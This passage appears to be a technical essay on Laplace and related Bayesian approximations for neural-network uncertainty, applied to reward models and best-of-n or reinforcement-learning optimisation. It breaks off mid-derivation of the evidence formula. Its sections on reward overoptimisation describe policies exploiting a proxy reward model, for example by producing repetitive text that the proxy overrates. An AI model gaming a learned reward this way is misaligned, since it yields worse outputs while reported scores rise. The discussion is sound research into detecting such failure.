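# Bayesian posterior approximations for neural network uncertainty and their use in conservative optimisation

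## Weight uncertainty, reward models and the problem of optimising a learned score

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training chooses one value for each weight, so the trained network returns a single output for each input, with no indication of how far to trust it. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over the weights, and measure the uncertainty of a prediction by how much the output varies across plausible weights. Nobody can compute the distribution over weights exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers use approximations, most often a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

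Error bars like these have many uses in machine learning, including a fairly recent one in training language models. Developers train these models partly against a learned score. A second network, the reward model, rates answers, and an optimiser pushes the language model towards answers with high ratings. The answers improve at first, but with further optimisation they get worse while their ratings keep rising, because the optimiser has moved on to answers that the reward model overrates. If each rating came with a trustworthy error bar, the optimiser could avoid answers with wide error bars.

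### From training to a posterior

Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training looks for weights that make the loss small, where the loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data, usually by taking many small steps against the gradient of the loss.

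The Bayesian account starts earlier, with a belief about the weights before any data arrive. Write w for the weights and D for a training set of n inputs x with their outcomes y. The prior p(w) is the initial belief. By far the commonest choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ for every weight, where λ, the prior precision, is large if one expects the weights to be small. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the outcomes in the data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

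p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on w. To predict the outcome y* at a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible networks in proportion to their posterior probability, and the result is the predictive distribution:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

Ordinary training is closer to this than it looks. Take the logarithm of Bayes' rule, put in the Gaussian prior, and flip the sign:

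−log p(w | D) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + constant

The sum on the right is the log loss (or cross-entropy), which people usually minimise when they train a classifier. The next term is weight decay. Its gradient is λw, so every training step shrinks each weight by a small fraction of itself. Anyone who trains with log loss and weight decay is therefore searching for the peak of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In practice the match is not exact. Most code averages the loss over the n examples, so the coefficient in the configuration file corresponds to λ/n. Some popular optimisers apply the decay separately from the gradient, and training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum.

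Ordinary training keeps only the MAP estimate and discards the rest of the posterior, even though many other weight settings may fit the data about as well. This matters mainly when those settings give different outputs at x*, because the trained network then returns only one of many values consistent with the data.

### Different kinds of doubt

Suppose that 70 per cent of people would prefer the first of two answers to a question. If seven out of ten people polled choose it, the estimate is 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.14, so an even split is still quite plausible. With ten thousand people, the standard error falls below 0.005. Uncertainty that shrinks like this as data come in is called epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, and more polling doesn't reduce it. In this example, there is always a 30 per cent chance that the next person will prefer the second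 answer. An output of 0.5 from a trained network could mean that the public is evenly divided or that the training data have no bearing on the case. The posterior can distinguish the two, at least in principle, because plausible weights all give roughly 0.5 when the public is divided, but give anything from 0.1 to 0.9 when the case is unfamiliar.

A model is calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the standard measure, expected calibration error. It is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by stated probability, finding the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averaging the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Because the measure is an average over a set of cases, a model can score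 well on it and still be useless. If the right answer is "yes" to 70 per cent of the questions in a pool, a model that outputs 0.7 for every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which questions have that answer. A model that is well calibrated on one set of inputs may also be poorly calibrated on another.

That last point matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is used on. The shift can be mild, as with a blurred photograph or a prompt with a few typing errors. The training data still contain similar inputs, so a sensible model loses some accuracy and should become less confident. The shift can also be extreme, as when a network that sorts handwritten digits is given a photograph of a shoe. The training data then barely constrain the output, which depends instead on the architecture, the prior and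 chance details of training. An uncertainty estimate that works under mild shift may fail on inputs unlike any in the training data, and optimising against a learned score tends to produce such inputs, as discussed below.

The main alternative to a distribution over weights is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task with different random seeds and sometimes on different resamples of the data. The average of their outputs is used as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ*, ensembles are the most common approach for reward models, often in a version that saves compute by having the members share one pretrained language model and differ only in a small network on top. Disagreement between members reveals only the errors they do not share. If every member has learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they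 will all give a high score to a long bad answer.

### Scores learned from preferences

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. People are poor at giving such numbers directly and much better at choosing between two responses, so the training data consist of choices. The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of responses a and b to the same prompt, then

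P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. This is a log loss, so, as above, a reward model trained with weight decay is roughly a MAP estimate, and there is a posterior over all the reward models that would explain the same choices. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) takes this view, with the Bradley–Terry rule as the likelihood.

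The rule depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, their preferences fix rewards only up to a separate constant for each prompt, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Part of the uncertainty in a single reward may therefore be uncertainty about this constant, which is irrelevant to which response is better.

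### Two ways to optimise a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model itself is unchanged. As n grows, the kept response comes from further out in the tail of the model's ordinary output. Researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses kept by best-of-n, of the logarithm of their probability under best-of-n divided by their probability under the original model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

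For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the model's ordinary responses that score below the one kept. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. At n = 12,500, the number of responses Yang and colleagues drew per prompt, this is 8.43 nats.

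The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide. Papers stated the formula as an equality for years, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even for very large n, the procedure can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The overshoot is negligible for n = 12,500 and paragraphs of text, because any particular paragraph is extremely unlikely, but it can be large for one-word answers.

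The other method is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights of the language model (the policy, in the jargon) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To keep the policy near its starting point, or reference, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). If one response's reward is β higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e, about 2.7, so a small β means strong optimisation. The unknown constant for each prompt multiplies all of that prompt's terms by the same factor, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Real training only approximates this solution.

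### The proxy rises and the gold falls

To find out when optimisation of a reward model goes wrong, researchers need to know how good the responses really are, at many levels of optimisation and precisely enough to fit a curve. Human ratings on that scale are very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI (2022, often cited by its 2023 conference date) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a method that most later experiments have copied. They treated the score from an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of a response and called it the gold reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model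 against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, flattened, and then fell, which is what the word overoptimisation refers to. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward counted from the starting policy, simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

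reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

This β is a fitted constant, not the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve is not symmetric, and it probably doesn't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before they ran n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so the fit there is a real prediction.

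Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward and reduced its subsequent decline. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so a budget in nats that is safe for one method cannot be assumed safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty made the gold reward settle earlier but did not improve it at a given KL distance, so the effect was about the same as stopping training sooner. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

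Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy were the gold reward plus such noise, picking high proxy scores would partly pick for lucky noise, and the expected gold reward would rise by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy, namely Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). That fraction is a half when the variances are equal, and it is always positive, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. Gao and colleagues think the decline is probably due mainly to distribution shift, though their experiments did not isolate this cause. Optimisation produces responses unlike those in the comparisons, and for these the relation between proxy and gold weakens. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The explanation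 fits what overoptimised text looks like. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a language model asked to name a company that gives back to the community repeated phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". The proxy scored this at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. Presumably the comparisons contained nothing like it.

The paper that introduced this set-up notes one of its limits. The experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they cannot show any gap between what annotators choose and what people actually want. A posterior over weights does not capture that gap either. If annotators reliably prefer confident but wrong answers, training on more of their choices will reduce the reward model's uncertainty while it continues to score those answers too highly.

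Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to find how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. That peak grew roughly like the square root of log M. Growth was clearly slow, since curves proportional to M or to its square root fitted badly, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Because they added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, the result may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Under their theory, the KL budget should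 grow like log M, so ten times the data would allow about 2.3 more nats.

### Where learned scores are still in use

Since 2025, developers have had a strong reason to avoid learned scores where they can. A short script can check a mathematics result against a known answer or run a program's test suite, and it doesn't become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, although the tests may be bad. *Where and What to Reward?*, a 2026 study of transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks, describes rewards from rules and verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, and learned reward models as the method used for open-ended prompts.

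Two technical reports from Chinese developers show this division in large training runs. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun used rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a checkable answer, it trained a generative reward model on human preference pairs. This is a language model that reasons about a response before judging it, and StepFun converted its verdict into a Bradley–Terry win rate against a fixed reference answer. DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dropping the conventional reward model with a single numerical output and having the language model itself grade responses to hard-to-verify tasks using written rubrics. These are two companies' accounts of their own practice, and others may differ, but they suggest that learned judgement is still used for everything a program cannot check. They also suggest that this judgement no longer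 always comes from a network with a single numerical output, which is the kind Gao and colleagues studied and the kind a weight posterior fits most naturally.

### What an error bar could add

A KL budget penalises distance from the reference policy without accounting for where the reward model has data. Two responses that are equally rare under the reference receive the same penalty, even if one resembles thousands of training comparisons and the other resembles none. The reward model's score is probably sound for the first and close to arbitrary for the second. A posterior over the reward model's weights is in principle sensitive to this difference, and one could subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the posterior spread is large.

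Overoptimisation cannot happen in the idealised case that Aouad and colleagues use in their proofs, where the proxy is the exact posterior mean of each response's reward, given the comparisons. For any policy that sees only those comparisons and the prompt, the average gold reward then equals the average proxy reward, however hard one optimises, because the posterior mean already discounts what the data do not support. A trained reward model does not guarantee this. Its score comes from a single setting of the weights, and its prior is usually a weight-decay coefficient chosen because training went well with it. Any posterior that is practical to compute around that setting is an approximation, and optimisation will push towards inputs far from the data on which it was checked. Can such an approximate posterior be used to detect where the learned score stops being reliable?

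## The Laplace approximation and its cheaper forms

Laplace's method approximates the true posterior with a Gaussian that a computer can store and evaluate. The Gaussian has the same peak as the true posterior and the same curvature at that peak. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace, and its use in neural networks to David MacKay in 1992. The method works on an already trained network without changing its weights.

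### A Gaussian fitted at the peak

Write L(w) for the negative log posterior without its constant, and ŵ for the MAP estimate, where L is smallest. Near ŵ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ∇L(ŵ)ᵀ(w − ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

Here ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry in row j and column k measures how much the slope along weight j changes when weight k moves. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term vanishes. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), hence

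p(w | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ))

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. The variance is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it rises steeply, because there a slight change of weights would fit the data much worse. The prior adds λ to every diagonal entry of H, so in a direction that has no effect on the fit, the standard deviation is 1/√λ, the same as under the prior.

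The derivation assumes that ŵ is a minimum and that the terms beyond second order are negligible wherever the Gaussian puts much probability. The largest omitted term is cubic, as *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so the error grows quickly with distance from ŵ. In practice, people also relax the requirement that ŵ be a minimum. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses the pretrained weights instead of the MAP estimate. It describes the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution and does not claim to cover all plausible weights.

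### One weight and ten comparisons

Take a reward model with a single weight, r = wz, where z is the number of sources that a response cites. Annotators make ten comparisons. In each, one response cites one more source than the other, and the better-sourced response wins eight times. Set λ = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry rule the better-sourced response wins with probability p = sigmoid(w), so

L(w) = −8 log sigmoid(w) − 2 log sigmoid(−w) + w²/2

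The derivative is 10·sigmoid(w) − 8 + w, which is zero at w = 0.897. Without the prior, the best fit would be w = 1.386, where sigmoid(w) = 0.8, so the prior has pulled the estimate about a third of the way towards zero. The second derivative is 10p(1 − p) + 1, where p = sigmoid(0.897) = 0.710. The data contribute 2.06 and the prior contributes 1, which gives 3.06 and a posterior standard deviation of 1/√3.06 = 0.572.

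With one weight, we can easily check the approximation by integrating the exact posterior numerically, which gives a mean of 0.942 and a standard deviation of 0.586. The exact posterior is skewed slightly to the right, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce, but the approximation is good.

The prior has to add to the curvature, but Daxberger and colleagues' formula for the Hessian has this sign reversed, presumably by mistake. Using the formula as printed would give a curvature of 2.06 − 1 = 1.06 here, and a standard deviation of 0.97.

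### From weights to predictions

A Gaussian over weights does not immediately give an error bar on an output, because a network's output is a complicated function of its weights. The usual solution is to linearise. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at ŵ. Then

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + g(x)ᵀ(w − ŵ)

This is linear in the weights but can still be as curved as you like in the input x. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the output has mean f(x, ŵ) and variance

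g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

The variance is large when the output is sensitive to combinations of weights that the training data constrain only weakly. In the example, the gradient of wz with respect to w is z, so the reward of a response has standard deviation 0.572|z|.

To calculate the standard deviation of the difference between two rewards, one uses the difference of their gradients. For responses with 100 and 101 citations, each reward has a standard deviation of about 57, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.572, because the same error in w moves both rewards together. Using the error bar on a single reward to judge which response is better would therefore overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 100.

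The probability of a preference is the sigmoid averaged over the Gaussian. If the difference has mean m and variance v, a standard approximation to this average is sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)). For responses one citation apart, the probability falls only from 0.71 to 0.70. For responses five citations apart, the trained weight alone gives 0.989, while the approximation gives 0.90 (numerical integration gives 0.91). The extra doubt seems reasonable because the comparisons never included a gap of five.

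However, averaging moves the probability towards one half but never past it, and it leaves the mean reward equal to the trained network's prediction. Unlike the exact posterior mean in Aouad and colleagues' idealised case, this mean includes no discount for missing data. Maximising it is therefore the same as maximising the trained network's prediction, so any caution has to come from the variance.

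### The Gauss–Newton matrix

For a network with p weights, the Hessian has p² entries. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, point out that the Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter language model would be a 7-billion by 7-billion matrix. At four bytes per entry, it would fill about 200 exabytes. The number of operations needed to invert it grows even faster, as p³.

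A neural network's exact Hessian may also fail to be positive definite, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes, and more memory would not fix this. If training stops at a point where the loss curves downwards in some direction, H⁻¹ assigns that direction a negative variance, which is meaningless.

Nearly everyone therefore starts by replacing the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. For a single training comparison, let f be the predicted reward difference, g its gradient, p the predicted probability that the first response wins, and y the outcome (1 or 0). By the chain rule, the Hessian of the log loss is

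p(1 − p)·ggᵀ − (y − p)·∇²f

The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second, which contains the network's second derivatives. The remaining term is positive semidefinite, so adding λI guarantees a valid covariance even when the weights are not at a minimum.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, consider two conditions under which dropping the term introduces no error. The first is that every residual y − p is zero, but they point out that such perfect predictions on the training data are unrealistic and would indicate overfitting. The second is that f is linear in the weights, so that ∇²f = 0. They conclude that using the Gauss–Newton matrix amounts to replacing the network with its linearised version.

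Many papers refer instead to the Fisher information matrix, which is the same matrix for the usual classification losses. The "empirical Fisher" is a different matrix because it uses the observed labels rather than averaging over the model's own predictions. Software often offers both.

### Diagonal, Kronecker-factored and low-rank curvature

The Gauss–Newton matrix still has p² entries. The crudest way to shrink it is to keep only its diagonal, which takes no more memory than the weights but treats them as independent.

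A small example shows what this can cost. Suppose a reward is w₁ times a response's length plus w₂ times the number of facts in it, and that in the training comparisons the two always rise together by one unit. The data then constrain only the sum w₁ + w₂. If the comparisons contribute a total curvature of 100 and λ = 1, the matrix is

H = [101, 100; 100, 101]

If a response is one unit longer than its rival but contains no more facts, the full matrix gives the difference in their scores a standard deviation of 0.71. Deleting the off-diagonal entries reduces this to 0.10. The diagonal approximation therefore understates the uncertainty for padded responses, which are the kind an optimiser would find. If the response has one more unit of both length and facts, the diagonal approximation slightly overstates the uncertainty, giving a standard deviation of 0.14 where the full matrix gives 0.10.

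Kronecker factors keep much more of the Fisher matrix than a diagonal approximation does, for little extra memory. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, and b is the gradient of the log likelihood with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient with respect to the weights is baᵀ. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the sum over the data of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (bbᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation replaces the average of these Kronecker products with the Kronecker product of the average aaᵀ and the average bbᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors have 34 million in total. Inverting the approximate block only requires inverting each factor.

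The Kronecker-factored approximation discards all correlation between weights in different layers and any statistical dependence between a layer's inputs and its gradients. The prior adds λI to the Kronecker product, and the sum is not itself a Kronecker product. Ritter, Botev and Barber, who brought the factorisation to Laplace's method in 2018, handled this with an approximation. Immer and colleagues handle it exactly. The eigenvalues of the Kronecker product are the products of the factors' eigenvalues, so they add λ to each product.

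Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal covariances did significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones on standard image benchmarks, and they advise against using diagonal covariances. More expressive covariances generally did better.

A low-rank approximation keeps the few directions of greatest curvature and treats all the others as if the data did not constrain them. It therefore tends to overestimate uncertainty, whereas the diagonal version in the example greatly underestimated it. Overestimating is probably safer for a conservative optimiser, but error bars that are wide everywhere don't help it tell responses apart.

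### Putting the Gaussian on fewer weights

Treating most weights as known also saves memory. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, keep a full covariance over fewer than 1 per cent of the weights and fix the rest at their trained values. They choose the subset by minimising the Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far one distribution must move to become another) between the subnetwork's posterior and the whole network's. That calculation is intractable, so for this step alone they treat the weights as independent. The squared distance is then the total variance of the weights left out, so they keep the weights with the largest variance.

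Fixing the other 99 per cent of the weights removes their contribution to every error bar. To compensate, the method multiplies λ by the fraction of weights kept, which makes the prior variance of the remaining weights about a hundred times larger. The paper reports that crude approximations did much less harm when choosing the subset than when computing the posterior over it. Memory is still a constraint, because one per cent of a 25-million-weight network is 250,000 weights, whose full covariance takes 250 gigabytes.

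The most popular subset is the final layer. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), most practical Laplace variants are of this kind. A reward model usually ends in a linear head, r = wᵀz, where z is now a vector of a few thousand features that the earlier layers compute from the prompt and response. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and pᵢ = sigmoid(wᵀdᵢ). Then

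H = Σ sᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI, where sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The reward of a response has variance zᵀH⁻¹z, and the difference in reward between two responses has variance dᵀH⁻¹d. Because the reward is linear in these weights, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian and linearised prediction is exact. The only remaining approximation is the Gaussian form. With 4,096 features, H takes 67 megabytes.

The factor sᵢ is at most ¼, when the model gives both outcomes equal probability, and falls to about 0.01 when it gives one outcome a probability of 99 per cent, so a comparison with a predictable outcome does little to narrow the posterior. *RewardUQ* gives this formula but omits the factor in its experiments, following earlier work on active learning (choosing which comparisons to label next), where recomputing every sᵢ after each update would be slow. Omitting it sets sᵢ to 1, which overstates the data's curvature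 at least fourfold. In the one-weight example, this gives H = 11 and a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.57. *RewardUQ* multiplies its standard deviations by an adjustable constant, which can correct a uniform error of scale, but the error is not uniform when some comparisons are much more predictable than others. As printed, the paper's training objective also averages the loss over the n comparisons while its Hessian sums over them, so the same λ corresponds to two priors that differ by a factor of n.

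The last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers map a repetitive, empty response to nearly the same z as a good one, the two will get nearly the same reward and error bar. Daxberger and colleagues nevertheless found that, for networks trained in the ordinary way, a Gaussian on the last layer typically did better than one on all the weights and required much less computation.

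Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large language model by keeping each large weight matrix fixed and adding to it a product BA of two thin matrices. With rank 8, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA method puts the Gaussian on these adapter weights, which number about six million for Llama2-7B. The posterior therefore covers every layer that has an adapter without including all the model's weights.

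The Hessian for six million weights would still take up 144 terabytes, so the method uses Kronecker factors. Because the adapter matrices are long and thin, one factor is only 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid training. Yang and colleagues store only a low-rank version of the large factor and build it incrementally, without forming the full matrix. Their later reward-model paper, described in the previous section, uses the same construction with the Bradley–Terry likelihood to get a variance for each prompt and response. The method treats the pretrained weights as fixed, although they are uncertain too.

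*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian adapters for multimodal models, includes Laplace-LoRA. Its version centres the Gaussian on the maximum-likelihood weights, found without a prior, but still includes λ in the covariance. In the one-weight example, this would give 1.386 ± 0.620 instead of 0.897 ± 0.572. The gap shrinks as data accumulate, but people most want error bars when the fine-tuning set is small.

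### Why weights drawn from the Gaussian predict badly

Linearised prediction often works much better than sampling weights from the Gaussian, running the real network with each sample and averaging the results. Sampling avoids one approximation, but it often gives terrible predictions, even on the training data. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on a small network fitted to a noisy sine wave. With a full covariance, and λ chosen by the evidence, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.85 with linearised prediction and 4.30 with sampled weights. Linearised prediction also did better with low-rank and last-layer covariances, under all four ways of tuning the settings. With a diagonal covariance, each method did better in two of the four cases. This is one toy problem, but Immer and colleagues report the same pattern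 on several standard classification datasets.

They explain that the Gauss–Newton matrix belongs to the linearised network, so the Gaussian describes which weights are plausible for that network, and to be consistent one should predict with it too. They illustrate this with a classifier that has only two weights, few enough to compare the Gaussian with very long sampling runs from the true posterior. The true posterior is skewed but the Gaussian is symmetric, so the Gaussian extends into a region where the true posterior has almost no mass. Weights from that region give wildly wrong predictions in the real network but reasonable ones in the linearised network.

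This still leaves the question of why the Gaussian should cover so many bad weights. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the problem to the fact that many different weights produce the same function. Their example is a network with two weights,

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling w₂ and halving w₁ changes nothing. The weights that give f(x) = x for positive x form a curve, w₁w₂ = 1, and no amount of data on positive inputs can distinguish between them.

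Suppose training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The curve there runs in the direction (1, −1). The data contribute no curvature in that direction, so the Gaussian keeps the prior's standard deviation, which is 1 if λ = 1. But the Gaussian spreads along a straight line, while the curve bends away from it. One standard deviation along the line, the weights are about 1.71 and 0.29, and the slope of the function has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Two standard deviations out, the slope is −1 on either side. More data would not help, because it would not narrow the Gaussian in this direction. In the linearised network, however, a step along (1, −1) leaves the slope at exactly 1.

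Large networks have many such directions. Each comparison adds one ggᵀ term to the Gauss–Newton matrix, so n comparisons can constrain at most n directions. Laplace-LoRA has six million adapter weights, and the UltraFeedback dataset, which *RewardUQ* uses for training, has roughly 62,000 comparisons. With those sizes, the prior alone limits at least 99 per cent of the directions. A weight vector drawn from that Gaussian would lie about 2,400/√λ from the trained one, where there is little reason to trust a local expansion. LoRA also has its own exact symmetry, since replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged for any invertible M.

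Roy and colleagues prove that, for the linearised network, the unconstrained directions have no effect on predictions for the training inputs. They also tested the effect of adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, which leaves fewer directions unconstrained. As they expected from their account, sampled weights underfit less. I find this explanation more satisfying because it explains why sampling fails mainly in networks with many more weights than data points.

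Linearised prediction solves the problem only locally, though. If training had stopped at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, the function would be the same but its gradient with respect to the weights would differ. With one training example at x = 1, unit curvature from the data and λ = 1, the variance of the output at x = 1 is 0.67 for the first pair of weights and 0.81 for the second. The same function thus gets different error bars depending on where the optimiser stopped. To remedy this, Roy and colleagues replace the single straight step with many small ones that follow the bends, but this takes more computation. According to *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026), Miani and colleagues (2025) instead build the approximate posterior only from directions in which the Hessian is zero, so small moves in those directions do not change the fit to the training data.

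### Software and current scale

The most complete package is probably still laplace, a PyTorch library that Daxberger and colleagues released with their paper. It offers all the main forms described above. By default it takes a trained network, fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian to the last layer, tunes λ by the evidence, and uses the closed-form predictions. This adds negligible time at prediction. The laplax library is for JAX, another framework. It stores the curvature matrix only if the user requests it, and otherwise uses a routine that multiplies the matrix by a given vector. At its release in 2025 it had full, diagonal and low-rank versions, but Weber and colleagues had not yet added Kronecker factors. *RewardUQ* has its own Python package for reward models, which includes the last-layer method.

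How large a network these methods can handle depends on how much of it the posterior covers. *RewardUQ* (2026) used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but its Laplace posterior covers only the linear head. Laplace-LoRA covers about six million weights in a 7-billion-parameter model and ignores correlations between layers. Antorán Cabiscol's Cambridge thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), went furthest in keeping correlations. It applies linearised Laplace to all 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.2 million pictures in a thousand classes. Antorán Cabiscol believes this was the first Bayesian treatment at that scale that did not assume some independence between weights.

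He did this without storing a covariance. In a linear model, one can draw a sample from the posterior by adding suitable random noise to the targets and the prior mean, then refitting the model. The fit is a quadratic minimisation, which stochastic gradient descent can solve for networks of modern size. Each sample requires a training run of the linearised model, and the spread of the samples' predictions gives the error bars. Nobody appears to have done the same for a reward model with billions of weights.

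Even with an exact covariance, developers would still have to choose λ. It sets the standard deviation in every direction that the data do not constrain, which in a large network is nearly all of them. The width of the error bars on unfamiliar responses therefore depends heavily on λ, which most developers picked for other reasons.

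## Choosing the prior by the evidence

In 1992 David MacKay proposed choosing the λ under which the training data are most probable. He credited the framework to Steve Gull and John Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images.

### Three levels of inference

The framework, as set out by MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, applies Bayes' rule at three levels. At the lowest level λ is fixed and the weights are unknown:

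p(w | D, λ) = p(D | w) p(w | λ) / p(D | λ)

The denominator, which ordinary training can ignore, depends on λ. It is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over all weights in proportion to their prior:

p(D | λ) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w | λ) dw

At the next level, λ is the unknown and the evidence replaces the likelihood, so p(λ | D) ∝ p(D | λ) p(λ). If the prior is flat in log λ, the most probable λ is the one with the highest evidence. At the top level, the unknown is the model, such as its architecture, and we compare models by their evidence averaged over λ.

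MacKay writes that he was uneasy about this at first, because it seems to mean choosing the prior after seeing the data. The exact method averages the posterior over every value of λ, weighted by p(λ | D). Using only the best value approximates this average accurately if p(λ | D) has a sharp peak.

### Fit against flexibility

The integral is intractable for a neural network, but the Laplace approximation turns the integrand into a Gaussian, whose integral has a closed form. Let k be the number of weights and C the curvature that the data contribute, so that C + λI is the Hessian of the previous section. Then

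log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² + (k/2) log λ − ½ log det(C + λI)

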